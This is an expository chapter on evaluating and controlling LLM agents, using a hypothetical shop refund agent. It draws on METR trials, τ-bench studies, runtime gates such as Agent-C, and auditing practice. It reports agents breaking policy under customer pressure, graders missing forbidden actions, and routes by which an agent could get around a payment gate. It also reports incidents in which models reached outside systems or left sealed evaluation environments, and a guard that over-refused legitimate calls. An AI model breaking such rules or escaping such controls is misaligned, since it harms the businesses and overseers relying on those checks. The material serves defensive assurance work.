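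Software updates can also make user complaints harder to interpret. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic updates Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates searches to other agents. Because an update could arrive in the middle of a long run, the team keeps the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moves users to the new one. Anyone studying complaints from this period needs to know which version each user had.

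Comparing a pilot with the months before it is also risky, because the kinds of cases may differ. If the pilot starts in January, the agent will handle many returns of unwanted Christmas presents, while the staff handled mostly ordinary returns in the months before.

### Randomised trials

The shop can avoid that problem by sending a random half of the requests to the agent and the rest to staff, so that the two groups have similar customers, products and dates. It can then compare how long customers wait, how many give up, and how many refunds are wrong. Small differences take many requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of customers who give up, the shop needs about 6,700 requests in each group, which is six weeks of all its requests.

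METR's trials of AI coding tools show how well this design can work and how it can fail. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. The results to date are in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

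| Developers | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and Becker and colleagues think the estimates are probably too pessimistic about AI's benefit. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so those most enthusiastic about it didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report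 how long any one task had taken.

Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it doesn't account for the tasks and people that never enter the trial. TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that these omissions mattered. TFD estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were holding back from the trial.

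In a survey by METR (2026), developers estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. The first trial, however, measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the survey estimates. One is that its own staff, who knew that developers had misjudged their speed before, gave lower estimates than any other group.

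METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. No one had to work without AI, and participants couldn't withhold tasks from the study. But the pilot measures progress on only one task, which METR chose, and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

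A refund trial would have fewer of these problems, since customers don't choose their group. But the two groups share an approver. If the agent sends more refunds for approval than the staff did, the staff's customers will also wait longer, and the comparison will make the agent look better than it is. The shop could instead assign whole weeks to the agent or the staff, but the trial would have to be much longer.

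### What happens after release

A delay like that can cancel out much of an agent's benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of software work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, possibly by chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

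Much of the extra code was waiting for people to review it. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more of the code back. A benchmark of coding ability would have shown the increase in code but missed the effect on review, because it doesn't include reviewers with limited time. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a faster conversation followed by a longer wait for approval.

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so this result depends on the assumption that firms which adopted early would otherwise have developed like the rest. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by arguing that the time needed for legal approval and small trials varies widely between firms, for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm that wants to grow quickly might also push for faster legal approval. The records also end in March 2026, before the strongest current agents came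 out.

A single organisation can monitor its own agent after release without a comparison group. The refund shop could record how many customers leave a conversation unfinished, how many come back about the same order, how many days refunds take to arrive, and how long the approver looks at each request. It also has to talk to a few customers who gave up, because people who no longer expect an answer don't complain.

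Such records can show that something is wrong without showing why. Users of Claude Research provided validation evidence when they reported that it missed information that was easy to find. According to Ge and colleagues, the team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools until it added tracing to the live system, which showed the engineers what to repair.

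Published evidence about agents in long-term service is scarce. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers on building agents and found plenty of controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers by their main concern. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt with how agents behave in evaluations, while only 14 dealt with whether evidence stays valid as the agent and its surroundings change. These counts don't measure the quality of the work, but a buyer who asks a supplier for a year of field results shouldn't expect much help from the literature.

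### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent breaks the approval rule in fewer than one large refund in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 large refunds without a violation, by the zero-failure formula, which takes 30 months at 1,000 a month. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 refunds, or almost four years.

The agent system would have to stay the same for all 30 months. A shop that finished in December 2026 would have frozen its agent in June 2024, with a model about as old as the oldest in METR's merge study. The shop would have strong evidence about the agent, but the agent would be too outdated for anyone to want.

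A larger company, with 100,000 large refunds a month, could reach 30,000 in about nine days. But those nine days may not include Christmas, a product recall or a new kind of fraud, so they are poor evidence about the rest of the year.

Engineers faced this difficulty long ago with software whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets like those in civil aviation, where a system may be allowed one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They argued that no statistical method makes it feasible to show that software meets such a target. Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers would help if the programs failed independently, but proving that they do would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

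Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record justifies someone in expecting. For a person who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time *t* without failing will last a further time *s* is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. So after 30 months without a violation, and with no other evidence, the shop has even odds of getting through the next 30 without one. Knowing how the engineers built the system can improve those odds. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could ever make up the difference between the reliability that testing can feasibly show and one failure in a billion hours.

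The refund agent doesn't need to meet aviation's standard. The shop may be content to show that violations are rarer than one in 1,000, which takes three months, and spend its effort on limiting how much each violation can cost. But the classical argument shows that a few good months can't prove that a serious failure will practically never happen, though suppliers often offer them as proof.

### A good average with a bad exception

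Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record than most agents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

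The two facts are compatible. Construction closures make up a tiny part of 270 million miles, so cars could handle them badly every time and barely change the average. And since these incidents injured nobody, they wouldn't count in a comparison of injury crashes. Waymo's figure is good evidence that its cars hurt fewer people, but it doesn't measure how they treat a police roadblock, which a regulator also has reason to care about.

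The refund agent would have the same kind of exception if it always skipped the approval for gift-card payments. The shop would find this only by breaking its results down by type of request, and for rare types it may have too few cases to conclude anything. The shop can still let the agent handle the types where its record is good and keep it out of the rest. California did this with Waymo, whose cars kept carrying passengers on city streets after they could no longer do so on freeways.

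## Enforced controls: what is prevented whatever the agent chooses

If the shop's agent handles gift-card refunds badly, the shop can tell it to pass those requests to staff, or change the agent's account so that its gift-card payments fail. Only the account change is an enforced control, because it works whatever text the model produces.

A control changes what an agent system can do, whereas tests, evals, monitors and pilots only give people information about it. This makes a control useful even to a shop that knows little about its agent. If no payment above €200 can be sent without approval, the shop doesn't have to estimate how often the model would try to send one unapproved.

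A safeguard on a supplier's list is only a claim that a control exists. It becomes evidence when someone shows that the control is present in the running system, covers every way of doing the forbidden thing, and works when an agent triggers it.

### Three places for the €200 limit

The shop can put its rule about large refunds in the prompt, in the agent's code or in the payment service.

A sentence in the prompt makes the model more likely to look for an approval but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model responds to the whole conversation, and a persistent customer writes much of it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the simulated shop in τ-bench. The prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already had. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on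 a PayPal refund, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue one.

In the agent's code, a script enforces the rule. The harness passes each proposed payment to the script, which lets the payment tool run only if it finds a matching entry in the approvals register. Otherwise, it returns a refusal to the model. No argument from a customer can change the result. But the script checks only the payments that the harness passes to it. If the agent can also run its own programs, and those programs can read the password for the payment provider, they can send a payment without this check.

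The payment provider can refuse any payment above €200 from the agent's account, whichever program sends it. This limit still holds if an engineer adds a new tool or replaces the model. But the provider has no access to the shop's approvals, so it can only apply the same limit to every payment, and larger refunds must be paid another way. For example, the employee who approves them could pay them from a separate account that the agent can't use.

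| Where the rule is | What the shop gets | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fewer unapproved payments | The model follows the instruction, and only an eval can estimate how often it does |
| Gate in the agent's code | No large payment through this code without a matching approval | Every payment passes through the gate, the agent can't alter it, and the approvals are current and genuine |
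| Payment service | No single payment above €200 from the agent's account | The agent can't use another account or raise the limit, and the provider applies it correctly |

A ceiling on single payments doesn't limit the total. If an agent wrongly paid €200 on each of 1,000 requests, the shop would lose €200,000 and the ceiling would block none of the payments. The agent could also get around the ceiling by splitting a large refund in two. The shop can add a limit per order and a limit per day. With a daily limit of €30,000, the agent can't pay out more than €30,000 in a day. An eval can't guarantee this, because the agent's worst day may not resemble the trials.

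The three placements also work well together. The prompt leads the model to ask for approvals, so the gate rarely has to block it, and the provider's ceiling limits the damage if the gate fails.

### Routes, facts and approvals

The gate's guarantee depends on the assumptions in the table, and each of them can fail in an ordinary shop.

The rule has to cover every route to the action it forbids. Schneider's example in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The rule takes one line to write, but a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the engineer has to find them all. The shop's agent might be able to give away money through a refund, a store credit, a price correction or a free replacement. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes like these in nearly all the open-source agent projects they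 reviewed. Schneider also requires the mechanism to be isolated from the program it controls. If the agent can write to the approvals register, it can create the entry that the gate checks for.

The facts the gate checks must still be true when the money leaves, but a manager might withdraw an approval in between. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied this gap with 16 kinds of database operation, such as granting someone a role. One of their designs checked authorization in a separate service and then made the change. When the researchers deliberately placed other changes, including withdrawals, between those two steps, 9.1% of all decisions ended in an unsafe change. When other programs made changes at random moments, the share was never above 0.5%. The shop's rate would normally be closer to the lower figure, though someone who could choose the timing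 would succeed more often than chance. The remedy is to make the check and the change a single database operation, or to have the payment service itself confirm the approval as it pays.

The gate also needs facts from a source other than the model. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that checks, before a change, whether a record's version number is still the one the agent read. When the model supplied the earlier number, it sometimes gave a wrong one that happened to match the altered record, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe change. There were no unsafe changes when the surrounding software recorded the number itself. The refund gate should likewise read the approval from the register and ignore anything the model writes about it.

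Nor can the gate distinguish a considered approval from one that the employee clicked without reading the request.

### Stopping a payment and making one happen

Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by only watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, so it can't compare that run with other possible runs. It also can't allow a violation now because a later step might correct it, since the run might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Every rule that fits these conditions is a safety property, a rule whose violations become certain at some definite point in a run.

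A gate can therefore stop forbidden acts but can't make required ones happen. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid for a service, the seller may do nothing except deliver it. A mechanism can enforce this rule by blocking everything else the seller tries to do. But a seller who stops work hasn't broken the rule, and the customer still has no service. No mechanism of this type can enforce the stronger rule that every customer who pays gets the service. Likewise, the refund gate can stop an unapproved payment of €340 but can't ensure that a customer who is owed €340 receives it.

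A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but a gate can't prevent one. If the rule is "Every approved refund leaves within five days", a monitor can report a violation once the five days have passed. A gate can only withhold actions, which doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. The limit is a safety property, yet no mechanism of this type can enforce it, so being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable this way.

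A program that can also act can do more, such as pay any approved refund that has waited four days. It would still depend on the payment provider being available, and the shop would need to test it as carefully as anything else that spends money.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) gives four questions for deciding whether a rule belongs in a gate. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task? Would the records later show what happened? The paper synthesises 24 sources and reports no new experiments, but its questions sort the shop's rules sensibly. For the €200 rule, the answer to all four is yes. The rule against promising things the shop doesn't offer isn't clear enough for software to apply, so a person has to judge whether it has been broken.

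### Agent-C

The €200 gate checks one payment against one register. Kamath and colleagues built a more general gate, Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against temporal rules about the whole run. Under one rule for τ-bench's shop, the agent may open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

When the model proposes to open an order, Agent-C adds the call to a copy of the run's history without carrying it out. It looks up the facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order. It then translates the history and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. If they can, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. After a set number of failed attempts, it leaves an error message for the model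 to read at the next step.

If the developers have access to the model's token probabilities, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the unfinished call and have the model continue from there. With commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5, it has to send the whole prompt again.

The solver accepts a call if some continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. For example, under a rule that the agent must close every file it opens, opening a file is allowed because the agent can still close it. But, as one would expect from Schneider's result, Agent-C can't make the model close the file. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, the session ends in an error state. The proof that Agent-C's runs obey the rules covers only runs that end normally.

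Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran each task three times. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, all 199 tasks | 77.4% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
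| Completed, ordinary retail tasks | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Completed, ordinary airline tasks | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The averages in the first row combine results for ordinary and hostile customers, which differ widely. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of retail tasks with a forbidden goal.

The gains in completed tasks are small. Sonnet 4.5's gain of 1.5 points on 50 airline tasks is less than one task. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent would have finished anyway by breaking a rule. Still, the gate didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, as a strict gate might be expected to do.

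A stricter guard can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy. On ordinary retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, it raised the share of runs that kept the rules from 38% to 77% but cut completed tasks from 26% to 10%, probably because it refused many legitimate calls. With Agent-C, the same model completed 53%. Agent-C's checks slowed the model, which took 44% longer than with no guard, averaged over the ordinary retail and airline tasks.

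The 100% means the agent kept the rules as written. Agent-C blocks every call that would break one of them, so a lower figure would have indicated a fault in Agent-C. The result is good evidence that the gate works, but it doesn't show that the rules are complete. For instance, the policy allows a refund to an existing gift card, while the formula accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. Other code has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

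Some rules also require the customer's confirmation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool for recording it, so the gate can check that the agent recorded a confirmation but not that the customer gave one.

Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the shop's data during a run, which real shops can't guarantee. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models. The most recent models in the Princeton reliability study broke fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, so the same gate would probably have less to correct today.

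### The cost of refusing harmless actions

A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the €200 rule. As Schneider points out, a mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, even if the stricter rule permits nothing. A buyer therefore needs to know which payments a gate wrongly stops as well as which it lets through.

Zheng and colleagues measured both. In their experiments, another program changes something after the agent has read a record but before it acts. Some changes, such as a failed validation of the data the agent is about to release, make the action unsafe. Others, such as a new entry in an audit field, are harmless. They compared three guards on 3,520 scripted decisions each, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

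| The guard refuses when | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Safely completed, all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record itself has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A written safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe change in these trials, while 45.5% of decisions without a guard ended in one. A buyer who asked only about safety would have rated the three equally. The last column is best used to compare the guards, because it also counts cases where another program had already produced the right result.

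Suppose that during one in ten of the shop's 1,000 large refunds a month, a courier or warehouse employee updates the order record after the agent has read it. A guard that refuses a refund after any change to the record would needlessly refuse about 100 a month. Customers would wait longer, and the staff who had to sort out the mistaken refusals would soon ask an engineer to switch the guard off.

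Checking only the written conditions can miss hazards they don't mention. Zheng and colleagues also tested five such hazards, including an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The guard with the best results in the table let all five through. The other two stopped three of them, including the expired approval, because they react to changes even when no written condition covers them. A shop could use one of the less precise guards for rare, irreversible actions and the more precise one for ordinary refunds.

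The guard's refusal message also affects how often models retry. In cases where no retry would have been safe, four small models retried after 48% of refusals when they learned only that the record had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy. They retried after 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. The guard still had to check every retry.

These percentages come from a mixture of harmless and harmful changes that the researchers chose, so they don't predict any particular company's refusal rate. The shop can measure its own rate by running the gate for a month without letting it block anything, then having someone review the payments it would have refused.

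### Isolation that was missing

A control can be missing even when everyone believes it is in place. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security exercises that a partner company had built. Each prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the misconfiguration until a review in July. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

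The assessment also criticises the models' conduct, but Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The sentence in the prompt described a control but did not enforce one, and may have made matters worse by leading the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. Part of this can be a simple deterministic test in which a program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address and should fail. The test takes seconds, but it covers only the routes it tries. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed environment through a previously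 unknown flaw, which a configuration check would probably have missed. Anthropic therefore also recommends examining the environment for weaknesses beforehand and monitoring each exercise as it runs.

### How auditors assess a control

Security auditors had procedures for checking controls long before language models. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the assessor determines whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. SP 800-53A gives the detailed procedures, which NIST (2022) updated to match its current catalogue of security and privacy controls.

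A refund gate could pass on the first two points but fail on the third, for example if most undeserved refunds are below the €200 limit.

SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. For the refund gate, an assessor could examine the written rule, the gate's code and the list of people who can change the limit. In interviews, the assessor could ask how the approving employee decides and what engineers do when the approvals register is down. To test the gate, the assessor would propose an unapproved €340 payment through every route, then repeat the attempts with the register disconnected. Some gates let everything through when they can't reach the data they need, and the written description may not mention this.

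Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. They assess the design by checking whether the control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, and the operation by checking whether it did work that way throughout the audit period.

Suppose an engineer switches the gate off during an outage on 10 March and forgets to switch it back on until 24 March. Tests on 1 March and 31 March would both pass, although about 470 large refunds went out while it was off. An auditor who drew 25 of the year's large refunds at random would have about a 38% chance of drawing none from those two weeks.

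Software can do better by comparing every large payment of the year with the register. That would find the unapproved payments, but it wouldn't reveal that the gate was off if every payment had an approval anyway. So the auditor also needs the history of changes to the gate and a log of its decisions. Koch and Wellbrock stress that people who rely on a guardrail may need evidence that it ran before the action. The approving employee's work also needs repeated checks, because a person can become less careful without anyone changing a setting.

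## What five checking methods found in the same 456 agent runs

An auditor who has checked the refund gate will often also have an eval score and monitor reports, perhaps from different months and versions of the agent. It is then hard to tell whether two good results confirm each other or cover different things. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applied five checking methods to the same recorded runs, so differences between the results come from the methods.

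### The runs and the methods

The runs come from the telecom part of τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent works for a phone company and another model plays the customer. The agent can look up accounts, request payments and restore suspended lines, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine problems, such as a badly seated SIM card. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted every task four times. Huang worked from the published recordings of these 456 runs.

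| Method | Kind of evidence | Runs flagged | Total so far | A run it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome grader | Eval | 231 | 231 | The agent restores a line after its contract has ended |
| Rule checker | Verification of the trace | 338 | 391 | The agent sells extra data to a customer who has plenty |
| Support checker | Verification of the trace | 117 | 401 | The agent works for 107 steps without fixing the fault |
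| Failure predictor | Forecast of the grader's verdict | 183 | 407 | The agent restores a line after its contract has ended |
| Gate, on recorded calls | Enforced control | 30 | 407 | The agent sells extra data to a customer who has plenty |

The failure predictor uses the early part of a run to estimate whether the grader will fail that run. Huang calls it a prefix monitor, but it isn't a monitor in the sense used for the refund agent because it doesn't check a specification. The study didn't include deterministic tests of the agent's code or validation with real customers, so it doesn't show what either would have added.

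### One method at a time

The outcome grader checks conditions at the end of a run, such as whether the phone has service. It failed 231 of the 456 runs, just over half. In seven of these, no other method found anything wrong. In one of those seven, the agent worked for 49 steps without fixing the fault, but it broke none of the rules Huang checked and never claimed success.

Huang drew the rule checker's twenty rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. In 452 of the 456 runs, the agent broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues also found Claude 3.7 breaking this rule. Huang left this formatting rule out of the totals. The checker found 540 violations of the other nineteen rules, counting each rule at most once per run.

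But 307 of the 540 violations come from four rules that the checker applied using information the agent didn't have about the task's hidden faults. One requires checking the phone's network mode when it is relevant to the fault. Many of these violations are probably incomplete troubleshooting, which is much less serious than restoring a line against company policy, but the total of 391 flagged runs includes both.

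The rule checker missed a run in which the agent sold a customer an extra gigabyte of data for $2, although the customer had used only 8.7 GB of a 15 GB allowance. The agent read this figure early on and told the customer that they hadn't reached their limit. After several failed repairs, it read the figure again, said there was plenty left, and then made the sale. It had followed every relevant rule on the list, because it had checked the usage and the price, and the amount was below the 2 GB maximum.

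A support checker looks for this kind of mistake. The full version records the premises behind each action, what contradicts them and what depends on them. If the agent learns that a premise is false, everything that depends on it loses support. Huang calls an action *grounded* if it has a recorded reason, and that reason and everything it depends on still hold.

Huang replaced the full checker with two simple tests. The first requires the agent to have seen that the allowance was used up before it sells data. The second requires a healthy diagnostic result from after the agent's last change before it tells the customer that the fault is fixed. The tests flagged five runs for data sales and 112 for claims of success, and the grader had passed 71 of these 117 runs. Some of the claims may have been reasonable, because customers in this benchmark run the diagnostics on their own phones, and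 a customer who reports a full signal gives the agent some reason to believe the repair worked.

In the run that the support checker missed, picture messages failed for six separate reasons. The agent never fixed the problem, but each of its actions had support. The predictor raised an alarm at the fourth step. The predictor is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here uses weighted counts of events in the run so far and in the last six steps. Huang trained it on the grader's verdicts, tested it on tasks left out of the training data, and set its threshold so that it would raise an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs.

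The predictor flagged 161 of the 231 failed runs and 22 of the 225 successful ones. Six of those 22 were new, which raised the total from 401 to 407. The flags are weak evidence that anything was wrong with these six, because the grader had passed them all. Picking 22 successful runs at random would have added about five new ones on average.

### Restoring a line after its contract has ended

The phone company's policy lets the agent restore a suspended line once the customer has paid all overdue bills, unless the line's contract has ended. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line and saw that its contract had ended 25 days earlier. It helped the customer pay an overdue bill, restored the line anyway and transferred the customer to a human colleague. The grader passed the run because the task required only the transfer.

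In the notation used for the refund rule, with ¬ for "not", the rule is:

□ ∀ line: ended(line) → □ ¬restored(line)

Once a record shows that a line's contract has ended, the agent must not restore that line. This rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The grader passed 22 of those 30, and the predictor raised no alarm in any of them.

This grader missed the violations because Barres and colleagues judge telecom tasks only by specific conditions at the end of the run. If one condition had required the line to still be suspended, the grader would have failed these runs. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, where the grader compares the final database with the expected one. In a sample of 120 runs, human reviewers confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the grader had failed all 11.

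Even a complete comparison of databases can't reveal a skipped check if skipping it didn't change the result. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Near-Miss* that 8% to 17%, depending on the model, of successful airline runs that changed the database lacked a required check.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites a finding that 27% to 78% of successes on the older τ-bench contain some kind of procedural violation.

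A gate can't apply the formula above directly, because it concerns what happens later in the run. But over a finished run, the formula is equivalent to one that looks back from each restoration:

□ ∀ line: restored(line) → ¬♦ ended(line)

Huang replayed the recorded restoration calls through a gate with this rule, and the gate blocked all 30 calls that broke the rule. It flagged no new runs, but it supports the claim that the agent can't restore a line after seeing that its contract has ended, provided that every restoration has to pass through the gate and the gate stores what earlier records showed.

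The guarantee holds only if the agent has opened the record and the record is correct. An agent that restores a line without opening the record has not seen that the contract ended, so this gate would let the call through. Another of the twenty rules requires the agent to read the record first, and it did so in all 83 runs where that rule applied.

### Two methods with one set of labels

The predictor and the grader flagged 161 of the same runs. If they had flagged runs independently at their observed rates, the expected overlap would have been 456 × (183/456) × (231/456), or about 93 runs. The rule checker and the grader flagged 178 of the same runs, compared with an expected 171. A buyer who saw only these figures might conclude that the predictor strongly confirms the grader's verdicts.

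The predictor's agreement with the grader isn't independent evidence, because the predictor learned from the grader's verdicts. Suppose the refund shop's grader wrongly passes every gift-card refund that lacks an approval. A predictor trained on the grader's labels will learn to treat these refunds as successes. Each such run then gets two good results from the same mistake. Huang therefore counts sources that share labels as a single source.

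The predictor can still be useful because it worked on tasks that weren't in its training data, and a warning at the fourth step gives staff time to intervene. Its predictions are evidence of how the grader will score a run, but they don't show whether that score is correct.

The predictor's training labels affected what it could find. When Huang retrained it on violations of the restoration rule, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Huang also tested three predictors on runs by a GPT-4.1 agent that had a more detailed policy. Those runs included 22 forbidden restorations. The predictor trained on outcomes caught none of them, the one trained on rule violations in general caught all 22, and the one trained on violations of the restoration rule caught 20.

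Shared labels don't fully explain the result. The grader failed eight of the Claude agent's 30 runs, and the predictor missed those too. At its usual detection rate of 70%, it should have caught five or six of them. One possible reason is that most runs with an ended contract passed the grader, so the predictor learned to associate an ended contract with success.

Asking the same judge twice adds even less independent evidence. Im had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, judge the transcripts of 2,160 runs twice. Its two verdicts agreed for 98.2% of the runs, but it passed all 11 runs with confirmed forbidden changes. The stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the 11. When Im added the company policy to Sol's prompt, Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the human reviewers considered entirely correct.

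### From outcome failures to rule violations

Huang proves that a company can't use its agent's failure rate, however carefully measured, to put an upper limit on how often the agent breaks a rule unless the company also estimates how many violations the grader passes.

Let V stand for a run that breaks the rule, F for a run that the grader fails, and B for a run that breaks the rule but passes the grader. Every violation is either in a run that the grader fails or in a run that it passes. If u is an upper bound on the probability of F, and b an upper bound on the probability of B, then:

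Pr(V) ≤ u + b

Without b, even a perfect eval result does not limit the violation rate. If the grader never checks anything the rule covers, an agent could break the rule in every run and still pass every time.

For example, suppose an eval gives the refund shop an upper bound of 4% on outcome failures, at 97.5% confidence. An engineer then draws 200 requests at random, runs the agent once on each, and finds no runs that broke the approval rule but passed the grader. The upper bound b on such runs is 1 − 0.025^(1/200), or about 1.8%, also at 97.5% confidence. The shop can therefore be at least 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule in no more than 5.8% of runs.

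This bound can be very loose because it treats every failed run as a possible violation. For the restoration rule, it would allow 231 + 22 = 253 violations, but there were only 30. An engineer who audits runs for hidden violations can usually count all the violations at the same time. If none of the 200 refund runs broke the rule, the upper bound from this direct count would be 1.5% at 95% confidence. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about evals than for calculating a violation rate.

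### The ledger

Huang records the combined results in a ledger. Like an assurance case (a structured argument that links claims to evidence), it keeps each claim together with its assumptions. Every entry names an obligation, the system it applies to, and the type of claim that would satisfy the assessor:

- An *exact* claim covers every run of the system, given stated assumptions.
- A *suite* claim covers a named set of runs, in which the rule applied at least a chosen number of times and the agent never broke it.
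- A *risk* claim puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, for a stated mix of tasks and at a stated confidence.

An obligation is *established* if the evidence satisfies the claim. It is *addressed but not established* if one of the methods could provide such evidence but hasn't, for example because the agent broke the rule. It is *unaddressed* if none of the methods could provide such evidence.

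| Obligation | System | Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one tool call per message | Without the gate | Suite | Established | The rule applied in all 456 runs and the agent never broke it |
| No restoration after a record shows an ended contract | Without the gate | Suite | Addressed, not established | The agent broke the rule in 30 runs |
| No restoration after a record shows an ended contract | With the gate | Exact | Established, on the gate's assumptions | The gate refuses every such call |
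| The other 19 rules | With the gate | Suite | Addressed, not established | Nobody has run the agent with the gate |
| No restoration if the contract has really ended | Either | Exact | Unaddressed | The methods see only the company's record |
| A low probability of breaking any of the rules | Either | Risk | Unaddressed | No method in the study provides this bound |

Seven of the twenty rules have an established suite claim. Each of these rules applied in at least 83 runs, but the claims cover only the recorded runs. Even for the rule about one tool call per message, the upper bound on the violation rate for similar tasks is 2.6% (95% confidence, treating the 114 tasks as the independent units). Such bounds don't apply to a real phone company's customers.

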